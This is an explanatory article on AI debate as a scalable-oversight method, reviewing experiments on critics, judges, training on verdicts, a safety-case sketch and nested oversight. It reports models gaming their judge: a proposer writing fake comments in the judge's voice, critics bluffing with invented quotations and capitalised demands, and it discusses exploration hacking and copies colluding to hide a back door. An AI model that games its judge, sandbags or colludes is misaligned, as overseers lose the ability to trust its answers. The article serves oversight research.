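One of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems shows what this kind of selection can reward. In a small case, a walker starts on the middle of three squares in a row and keeps moving to a neighbouring square at random. The program has to calculate the average number of moves the walker needs to visit all three squares. Sonnet had guessed a formula from a single worked example, and that formula gives 6 for this case.

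One critique also worked out 6, so it had no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique worked out 4 and said this proved the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The right number is 5, because the walker needs one move to reach the first end and then four more on average to reach the other. The second critic was right to reject the formula, but its own calculation was also wrong. A judge that has to answer in one word cannot redo the calculation. If the formula had correctly given 5, the same critique might still have persuaded the judge to reject it.

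### Time spent solving the problem

The proposer could instead use the extra time to find a better answer. Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer additional private reasoning, up to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal, and its solutions improved in all three kinds of task. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the Lean proofs.

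So an organisation with more computation available has to decide how to use it. If Ruth's proof is wrong because she didn't think it through, letting her try again may be better than having Karl criticise the proof and Ruth defend it.

In the main experiment, the debaters had no private reasoning because it would have cost too much. This put the critics at a disadvantage. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them. Critics that could first check their objections in private might have gained more from the extra time.

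### A guessing game with adjustable skill

In another 2026 experiment, researchers reused OpenAI's hidden-pixel game, where they could control the agents' skill more precisely. The judge was a small image classifier that saw four of an image's 36 squares and had to choose among ten classes, such as the ten digits. In consultancy, one agent named a class and revealed four squares to support it. In debate, the agent revealed two squares, and a critic revealed the other two to try to make the judge less confident in the named class.

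The agents tried to name the class that the judge would find most convincing, whether or not it was right. At full strength, they calculated the best possible moves against this judge. To weaken them, the researchers made them choose at random from their best few moves, or from their best few hundred. At the weakest setting, they chose squares at random.

The researchers used three collections of images, each in its original form and in a version without the simplest statistical differences between the classes. The first percentage column shows how often the judge was right when it saw four random squares. The other columns show how often the agent named the right class.

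| Images | Judge with four random squares | Agents choosing squares at random | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

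As the consultant grew stronger, the judge named the right class less often in all six collections, by between 3 and 23 percentage points, because the consultant had learned to find the rare sets of squares that fooled the judge. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly the same in debate, where a consultant that had relied on four misleading squares could choose only two.

But debate hardly improved on agents that chose squares at random. Such an agent names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four squares. This ensemble combines many weak judgements into a better one without skilful debaters. Debate between equally strong agents beat the ensemble by less than 3 points, even at debate's best setting. The critic mostly stopped the other agent from exploiting the judge and did little to help the judge see more in the image. This fits the follow-up to Arcadia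 Alignment's experiment, where averaging over critiques helped more than choosing the strongest.

The ensemble works here because random squares from a picture usually contain some evidence of what it shows. Random lines from a long contract would rarely settle a legal question, so a judge would still need someone to find the relevant clause.

These judges had been trained on random squares rather than squares chosen to win. When the researchers trained new judges on the game itself, debate lost its advantage. With judges that could see the named class, the consultant named the right digit 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 94.1% in the two-turn debates. The new judges mostly accepted the agent's claim but had learned to penalise it when the squares showed it was false. If Sam knows that Ruth chooses her evidence to win, he may already be protected from some of the tricks that Karl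 would expose. But the researchers could train their judges this way only because they knew what every image showed, so nobody can do the same for Sam on questions whose answers are unknown.

### More turns and longer speeches

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues tested whether giving each side time to answer the other's points helps the judge. They removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening statement. This made no measurable difference in the three pairs of models where debate had helped. The judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen models, the macro-F1 score was 84.6 without rebuttals and 83.3 with them. In the other two pairs, debate didn't help with or without rebuttals.

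The rebuttals in Arcadia Alignment's experiment did help with programming problems, perhaps because its critics had to attack every solution and could never concede. When a solution was correct, their objections were mistaken, and a rebuttal gave the proposer a chance to show this. The critics in the May study were free to agree with the proposer, so they probably raised fewer false objections, and rebuttals may have been less necessary.

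Earlier studies also found little benefit from extra turns. Kenton and colleagues report that changing the number of turns had little effect. Khan and colleagues tried one to six rounds, and their AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. Khan and colleagues kept three rounds in their main experiments so that each debater could criticise the other and then defend itself.

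The study concluded that the wrong side must become more persuasive to AI judges as a debate goes on. But GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger judge, rated the wrong side's draft arguments as less convincing in later rounds. Both could be true if weak judges lose track of long debates while strong ones get better at noticing a bad case, but the study didn't test this.

In the guessing game, the agents could reveal the same four squares over two turns or four. With the original judges, the number of turns changed the results by less than half a point. With the judges trained on the game, accuracy on digits fell by about five points with four turns. The researchers had no clear explanation, but the agents may have searched less thoroughly at each turn, because they compared only 6 squares at a time instead of 36 pairs.

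Longer speeches are harder to assess because AI judges tend to prefer them regardless of content. Khan and colleagues held a tournament with arguments of about 100, 200 and 300 words. Longer arguments won more often, and the judge even preferred them to shorter, more truthful ones. The researchers set strict word limits in their main experiments so they could tell whether a debater had found a better argument or just written more.

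People seem to cope better with length. In a series of tests, human judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%, even though one test included both arguments of about 100 words and arguments of more than 300. Nine of the 16 judges who answered a survey said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. However, these texts were short by the standards of real disputes, where an extra 200 pages could take a judge several days to read, compared with a minute for an extra 200 words.

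### Do longer exchanges inform or persuade?

Sam learns from an extra turn if it gives him something new that he can check. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying what their debaters could say. Judges were most accurate when debaters could show only verified quotations from the story, and least accurate when debaters could use only their own words. Adding the debaters' own words to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the wrong side more ways to explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues still allowed both, since real exchanges contain both and people find such exchanges easier to read.

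In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones. A fourth turn would have helped these debaters only if they had found better evidence.

When only one side speaks, longer explanations can make the judge more likely to accept an answer without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues found that a proposer's explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions to grid puzzles but also led them to approve more wrong ones. In their preliminary test with a second consultant on programming problems, the smaller judge's score fell from 69.4 to 63.8. The larger judge's score rose by 2.1 points, but this could easily have been chance.

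Even an unopposed speaker can become less persuasive over time if the judge asks questions. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judge questioned the consultant between rounds, and accuracy improved with more rounds. Consultants on both sides became less persuasive, which suggests that the judge grew less inclined to accept whatever it heard. In debates, however, human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and AI judges were slightly less accurate with them. Questions may not have helped because the opponent was already asking what the judge would have wanted to know.

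Whether a long exchange informs the judge therefore depends on what the extra turns contain and who controls them. But all these exchanges were short. Khan and colleagues limited a whole transcript to 900 words. A strong agent that can talk to the same judge for weeks could learn which arguments persuade that person, and these experiments don't show how well a judge would resist them.

### More time for the judge

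A judge could use extra time to reconsider the case. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge each debate three times, reasoning step by step, and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by 4 points and removed about a fifth of the errors. Further votes didn't help. In consultancy, repeated voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting can correct a mistake that the judge makes in only one of three attempts, but a judge misled by a consultant will probably be wrong every time.

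Extra reasoning by the judge has helped less than one might expect. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before answering, the only considerable change was an improvement on programming problems when there was no critic. Kenton and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

Requiring the judge to check can even backfire. The original instructions in the May 2026 study told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before ruling. Elasky and colleagues looked at debates where the judge first agreed with both debaters that a solution was correct, then rejected it after reading the rebuttals. In these debates, the judge had often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes. A simpler prompt without these instructions raised the score from 69.2 to 77.4 in consultancy but hardly changed it in debate.

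They also tried a larger judge, the same size as the debaters. It scored 80.5 in consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the smaller judge, but in debate the two scored almost the same, 83.7 and 83.3. The larger judge could find on its own many of the errors that the smaller one had needed the critic to point out. So if Sam gets more capable, or has enough time to work like someone more capable, he may need Karl less but reach no better a verdict than he would have with Karl's help.

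A tool could help more than extra reasoning, because it can settle a point that the judge would otherwise have to guess. The judges' only tool in these experiments was the automatic check on quotations, and they did worse without quotations they could trust. In the programming tasks, the judges couldn't run the code. The researchers identify correct solutions by running them against hidden tests, so a judge with those tests would hardly need a debate. But Sam could often run the code on a few inputs of his own. A useful experiment would let the judge run the code a few times and test whether the debaters help it choose the right inputs.

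### Who gets the extra time?

The effect also depends on which agent gets the extra time. In this table, the challenger is the critic in a proposer–critic debate. "Not tested" means none of these experiments isolated that case.

| Who gets more time | What theory predicts | More time to think | More time to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | The truth can win on harder questions, unless nobody can find the flaw in a false argument | Judges more accurate (Khan and colleagues), little change (Kenton and colleagues) | No measurable change from rebuttals (Elasky and colleagues), little change from more turns (Kenton and colleagues) |
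| Only the truthful debater | Helps until this debater can carry out every step of the computation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Only the untruthful debater | No help against an opponent who can carry out every step, but otherwise helps to hide flaws or exploit the judge | Not tested | Not tested |
| Only the challenger | Finds more real errors, but may also produce more convincing false objections | No measurable gain (Arcadia Alignment), slightly more truthful answers in the guessing game | One critique without a reply brought nearly the whole gain (Elasky and colleagues) |
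| The judge | Needs little extra time if the debaters can narrow the dispute, and otherwise has to check more of the argument | Gain of 4 points from repeated votes (Khan and colleagues), little change from reasoning (Kenton and colleagues) | No gain from questions to debaters (Khan and colleagues) |

With a stronger critic in the guessing game, the other agent named the right class slightly more often, because false claims became harder to defend. But the judge's own reading of the squares became less accurate, because the critic was better at choosing squares that hid the answer. Likewise, a tougher Karl could make Ruth more careful about what she submits but leave Sam more confused about why it works.

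The two untested rows matter most when one agent has far more time than its opponent. Khan and colleagues' tournament included unequal debaters, but they differed in their underlying model as well as their number of drafts, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of time. Consultancy for a wrong answer comes closer, because only the untruthful side has any time to argue, and extra drafts there made judges less accurate. A simple, direct test would be to give the wrong side 16 drafts and the right side one, then swap them, and compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy when both sides have the same number.

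### Reading everything or halving the dispute

These experiments found far less benefit from extra speaking time than theory predicts. In theory, the debaters use each extra exchange to narrow their disagreement, which can let the judge settle a harder class of problem, but in most experiments an extra round just gives the judge more to read.

Suppose Ruth's argument has 1,024 steps and Sam needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all would take him about 17 hours, or about 34 if Ruth doubled the length of her argument.

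Now suppose Ruth and Karl halve the dispute, as they did with the booking requests, and Sam needs five minutes in each round to see which half they still disagree about. After 10 rounds he has one step left to check, so he needs 51 minutes in total. Doubling the length adds one round, which raises the total to 56 minutes. As before, this works only if Karl can tell which half contains the mistake.

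Current experiments mostly resemble the first case. Judges read the entire transcript in the story debates, the May 2026 study and Arcadia Alignment's experiment. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's proposal was stricter, because its judge would assess only one part of the argument. Guan and Hou's debates split claims into smaller ones, but only to a shallow depth. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims. Testing such protocols would require arguments too long for the judge to read in full, because a judge who can read everything gains little from halving.

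## What happens when the verdicts train the stronger agent?

In most of the experiments so far, the verdicts did not change the debaters. When verdicts are used as rewards in training, a judge's mistake can affect later disputes, because the stronger agent can learn to cause the same mistake again.

Suppose one in 1,000 of Ruth's functions carries a comment saying that the security team has already approved the code. Sam passes every function with this comment, broken or not, and half of the others. At first, the comment barely changes Sam's measured accuracy, since it affects only 0.1% of his verdicts. But suppose each round of training makes Ruth's habits more or less common in proportion to how often they earn a pass. Each round then doubles the ratio of functions with the comment to functions without it. After ten rounds, the comment appears on about half of her functions, and after 20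 rounds, on 99.9% of them.

Choosing the best of many drafts puts some of the same pressure on a judge as training does, but it can only find tricks the model already uses now and then. Training can develop a rare trick into something the original model would never have written.

### Earlier training runs

The first attempts to train debaters used stories that the judge could not read. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes runs in which the debaters were versions of Claude 2 and the judge was trained alongside them on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate. It was less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other, and arguing for the correct answer gave only a limited advantage against a stronger opponent.

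In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. Training a consultant brought no such gain. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

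The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, probably because the consultant had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

We can learn little from either experiment about a judge less skilled than the debaters. In the 2024 study, the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo and the debaters were Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, so the judge was probably more capable than the debaters, except that it didn't have the story. The debaters also had to defend assigned answers, so training could make them better at arguing but not at finding the right answer.

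### One training step

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems. With Ruth as the proposer, Karl as the critic and Sam as the judge, one step goes like this:

1. Ruth receives a problem. She reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Karl reads the solution but not her private reasoning. He also reasons in private, then writes a short critique.
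3. Sam reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Ruth's final answer is correct. He does this eight times independently.
4. Ruth's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts that favour her. Karl's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour Ruth, she gets 0.75 and Karl gets 0.25.
5. Training makes the text that earned high rewards more likely. Sam stays as he was.

Ruth and Karl are the same model with different instructions. In about half the cases, the model practises Ruth's part by writing several solutions to one problem, and each solution then gets its own critique and verdicts. In the other half, it writes several critiques of one solution.

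Nobody looks up the correct answer, so if Ruth is wrong and all eight verdicts still favour her, she gets the full reward of 1 and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

After training, the developers keep only Ruth's first answer and drop the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in their post about the work that they therefore accept a critic that may lie, as long as it leads the proposer to correct and well-behaved answers.

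### When reward rises and accuracy falls

The trained model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The experimenters knew the answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

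The capability gap was small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself, and the model it supervised started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call this model stronger because of what it could learn to do, rather than its initial ability.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
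|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | accuracy stayed near its best |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. To see how this can happen, suppose 70 of Ruth's 100 functions work. At first Sam passes 63 of the working functions and 9 of the broken ones, so Ruth earns 72 passes. After she learns some tricks, he passes 69 of the working functions and 27 of the broken ones, so she earns 96 passes even though still only 70 of her functions work.

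Brown-Cohen and Kenton measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. If Sam passes a working and b broken functions, and rejects c working and d broken ones, it is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

In the example, Sam's coefficient falls from 0.61 to 0.20. In the real runs, the judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

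The model that trained without a critic learned to write comments in the voice of the judge, or of an opponent who wasn't there. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. The solution included invented remarks in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge then retraced the argument and approved it.

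The judge's evaluations also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. Nobody was training the judge, so the solutions must have led it to check less.

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, or about 45% of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because there was only one run on correct answers, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. If the run on correct answers had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put the probability that debate had the better peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

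The experimenters consider the stability more important than the extra two points, and for practical purposes they are probably right. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there. But training was slower, because the experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of the practice went into solving problems.

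### A critic that fools the judge

The critic could also hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible text, its critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, probably because a proposer that always loses gets no reward whether or not its code works, so it can't learn from its rewards to write working code.

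The experimenters therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no limit, so it could examine every line of a solution, but it then had to choose which error to report. In one example, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression for positive numbers, and its answer relied on a case that cannot occur with such numbers. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

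This is a strong argument for giving debaters more thinking time than speaking time, at least with a judge like this one. But a cap can also stop Karl from explaining a subtle bug that takes 300 words to describe. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect training through debate to lead to judge hacking with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict the players.

Even with the cap, the critic's behaviour was not reassuring. It used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won it a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it hardly ever did. Some critics were told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but they came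 to behave just like critics told to attack, because both earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

The experimenters then widened the gap by taking away the judge's private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Adding a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable, even though the rebuttals were also full of capitals and accusations. The proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, so extra turns may help more when the judge is weaker.

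In a further test, the experimenters used correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues had found, in experiments without any training, that a critic needs to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The Google DeepMind result suggests that this isn't always enough, because a critic may detect that Sam is wrong and still be unable to persuade him.

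Simpler remedies did worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and splitting solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also discuss a 2026 experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Poor verdicts don't always stop the proposer from improving. If Karl attacks all of Ruth's code, she may still do best by writing the most solid code she can, as long as Sam occasionally lets good code through. But if Karl's attacks work equally well on good and bad code, Ruth loses that incentive to write solid code.

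### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of one concerns an AI company that does AI research with a system trained through debate. The system works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connections and sends out a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre. UK AISI does not think anyone can yet make a strong argument like this, but the sketch shows which premises it would need.

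One premise is that truthful play wins, meaning that when both debaters play as well as they can, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε. Since people can't check the answers directly, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every line of debate. If this procedure gives true answers and debate gives nearly the same ones, debate's answers are mostly true.

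Of the four premises, this one has the best theoretical support. The theorems about doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate cover questions with a written procedure or a stable argument. But nobody has shown that real research questions have stable arguments, and UK AISI's sketch has only a placeholder for that evidence. The imaginary procedure could also be wrong, for instance if a debater uses a word with different meanings in different parts of an argument. Cross-examination can expose this, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which doesn't penalize it.

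The company must also show that training finds this truthful play. The Google DeepMind runs give some evidence that training can at least settle down. When the experimenters set proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other, they found that most of the improvement came in about the first 40% of training, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. However, accuracy settled below the level the same model reached with correct answers. Either training failed to find better play, or the judge would not have rewarded it.

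Training can also fail to find good play because the model avoids it. If Karl always keeps quiet about a certain kind of bug, he never earns a reward for exposing it, so training can't reinforce that behaviour. This is called exploration hacking, and UK AISI knows of no reliable way to rule it out. It suggests, among other things, continuing to train Karl while Ruth stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

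Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested a mild version of this problem by telling the proposer to give convincing but wrong answers. Early on, one solution revealed the instruction by including the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, the proposer ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. However, an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a habit or goal from earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that weaker judges and longer debates can slow the recovery of debaters that start out underperforming.

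Next, the judge's errors have to be tolerable. UK AISI's argument depends on a limit on systematic errors, both for the people whose judgement counts as the standard and for the AI judge that imitates them. Nobody knows how low that limit must be. Trial debates could test people on mathematics, where the answers are known, but a judge that is reliable there may be unreliable on questions without a known answer.

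The Google DeepMind experiment supports this premise for one judge, one kind of problem and short critiques, but the runs without the cap show how quickly it can fail. When the experimenters used only 20% of the training problems, the model's mathematical ability carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge carried over almost as well as before. The experimenters suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. For example, once Ruth learns that Sam trusts any function with an official-looking comment, she can use this in later disputes too.

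A more capable judge might have fewer weaknesses, but it may still not be safe to train against. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model on its own verdicts fails for structural reasons when it has no correct answers to compare with. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something like a critic counteracts this. But their critic is trained against the same judge, so it can exploit the same flaws.

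The last premise is that the company keeps debating the system's answers and actions while it is in use, and keeps training it on the verdicts, so that the error rate stays below ε as the work changes. This only helps where single errors are not disastrous, because training can correct an error only after the system has made it. If Sam finds a double booking on Monday and Ruth learns from it by Tuesday, the theatre has lost the price of a seat, but training would come too late for an error that opened a dam.

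UK AISI therefore tries to show that serious sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, and sabotage requires 50 coordinated errors in a run. The system would make only about ten errors in an average run. But it could have the same average if it behaved perfectly in 99 runs and made 1,000 errors in the hundredth. The company needs to know that errors stay rare within each run, not just on average, and that the system can't coordinate errors across runs. As an extra check, the company would put each finished paper through several debates and use only the papers that passed all of them.

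None of the training experiments tested this premise. Google DeepMind used its critic only during training and measured accuracy on more problems of the same kind. The sketch's safeguards may be reasonable for a sealed datacentre, but they don't extend to uses where one bad action could do great harm.

### Could two copies stop opposing each other?

All these arguments assume that the debaters want to win. Within a single debate, they have no reason to cooperate, because their rewards always add up to 1, so whatever Ruth gains, Karl loses. But a model could come to care about something other than its reward in the debate. Suppose both copies want a hidden back door to stay in the theatre's software. Ruth writes it into the code, and Karl gives up his reward by complaining about the variable names instead of the back door. Sam sees what looks like a genuine dispute and passes the code.

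Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than two unrelated agents would. They share aims, and each may be able to predict what the other will do without exchanging a message. UK AISI raises a similar worry that separate runs of one system might coordinate simply because they are the same system.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that training should begin before the models are misaligned enough to collude. If Karl sometimes exposes a back door, he gets a reward close to 1 when he does and close to 0 when he keeps quiet. Training then makes him more likely to expose the next one, and Ruth less likely to write it. Collusion never starts, because in every debate one of them would get a higher reward by not colluding.

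This depends on Karl sometimes refusing to collude. If he never does, training has no example to reward, which is the exploration problem again. The developer also has to know that the models weren't colluding when training began, and can't establish this just by watching debates, because colluding debaters would try to make their debates look normal.

The Google DeepMind experiment came closest to testing this when it used the weakened judge and instructed both sides to help each other deceive it. The proposer had to give wrong answers, and the critic had to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Training still brought the proposer to roughly the same peak accuracy as debate with ordinary instructions, although the judge's verdicts were worse and the critic kept inventing errors. The reward was therefore strong enough to overcome the instructions to deceive the judge. It is untested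 whether the reward could overcome a shared goal that the models had learned for themselves and were trying to hide.

For models that may already be misaligned, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training them through debate first, then sometimes running full debates on their work while they are in use. Karl would then have spent a long time earning rewards by attacking Ruth before anyone relied on him to catch her.

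## How far apart can the levels be, and can the steps be chained?

Suppose Sam's rulings have trained Ruth so well that the company trusts her code. The company then brings in programmers who are as far ahead of Ruth as she is of Sam. Sam can't follow their disputes, but Ruth might, and the programmers she learns to trust could judge the next group. Whether this bootstrapping works depends on how wide a gap in skill one judge can handle and how many steps in a row have to succeed.

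In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how far apart the levels can be and how well the steps can be chained. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, including debate, and then calculated how a chain of such games would turn out.

### Ability in Elo points

Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If a judge has rating J and its opponent has rating D, the judge wins with probability

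1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

A judge with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. A judge rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Each model had a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Each model also had two ratings for each oversight game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent trying to defeat oversight. Engels and colleagues admit that the general rating is an imperfect measure of ability, because people may vote for answers they like rather than intelligent ones.

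A general gap of 400 points doesn't mean that the judge will lose ten debates out of 11, because general ability helps more in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues describe the connection with a curve that is flat, then rises in a straight line, then goes flat again:

- Below a general Elo of g₁, the model is too weak to play the game properly, and its game Elo stays at the lowest value.
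- Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general Elo adds α points of game Elo.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and more ability brings nothing.

With g₁ = 1,000, g₂ = 1,300 and α = 0.5, a model with a general Elo of 1,200 is 100 points above the lowest game Elo. Models at 1,300 and 1,500 are both 150 points above it.

The researchers checked the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. They asked language models to write programs for the game and had the programs play each other. The ratings roughly followed the curve, levelling off once the models had discovered the winning strategy.

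The upper flat part helps a weak judge if the protocol can get the judge there. Looking up a version number is as easy for Sam as for a brilliant programmer, so his weakness doesn't matter when a dispute ends in such a lookup. The halving method from the theory of debate is meant to end every dispute this way.

### Debate at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues followed the debate design from an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues. The main questions came from TruthfulQA, a question set that tends to elicit common falsehoods from models.

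Judges with a higher general Elo judged better, but debaters with a higher one were no better at defeating the judge. The researchers had expected this, because debaters argue both sides and more ability presumably improves both cases. They found a similar pattern with questions about long texts and with logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role.

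This looks promising for bootstrapping. Each new generation would judge better than the last, and the extra ability of the debaters would mostly cancel out. The estimates at a general gap of 400 points are much less encouraging:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
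| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate ranks first largely because guessing works better in it. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas a player who moves at random almost never wins the other games. If 51.7% is the chance that a single ruling is correct, Sam would do almost as well by tossing a coin. The figure is also a rough projection, because it assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. Judges in several of the experiments with hidden stories did far better.

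The games also differ in why stronger opponents win. In Backdoor Code, more capable models beat the overseer more often because their back doors were more likely to work, but the back doors were no harder to detect. A widening gap in that game is therefore weak evidence that stronger models are better at deceiving.

### Dividing the gap

Instead of asking Sam to judge someone 500 points above him, the company could train a series of programmers, each 100 points above the last, and have each one judge the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. If the total gap is G, the chain has k equal steps, and a step of size G/k succeeds with probability q(G/k), then the whole chain succeeds with probability

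q(G/k)^k

Smaller steps raise q, but every extra step is another chance to fail. The best k balances the two.

A simple case in their model shows how. Let each extra point of general Elo add one point of game Elo, for judges and debaters alike. Let A be the judge's head start, meaning the number of game points by which it outranks a debater of the same general ability. Then

q(G/k) = 1 / (1 + 10^((G/k − A)/400))

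The table uses a total gap of 500 points. The head start of 200 comes from an example that Engels and colleagues plot, and the head start of 600 shows the results for a more favorable game.

| Steps | Each step, A = 200 | Whole chain, A = 200 | Each step, A = 600 | Whole chain, A = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% | 92% | 79% |
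| 5 | 64% | 11% | 95% | 76% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% | 96% | 66% |

With the smaller head start, two steps are best, but they raise the chance of success only from 15% to 18%. This judge would lose 24% of the time even against a debater of equal general ability, so no step, however small, can succeed more than 76% of the time. With the larger head start, three steps are best. When the head start is very large, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one step per 174 points. With no head start, Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best.

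Engels and colleagues found some games in which a single large step had about a 5% chance of success, while the best chain of smaller steps had about a 95% chance. These games heavily favour the judge when the two sides are close in ability.

The same trade-off applies without Elo ratings. Splitting a large step into two smaller ones helps only if each smaller step has less than about half the large step's risk of failure. If the large step fails 10% of the time and each smaller step fails 5% of the time, the chain succeeds 90.25% of the time, compared with 90% for the large step. If each smaller step fails only 2% of the time, the chain succeeds about 96% of the time.

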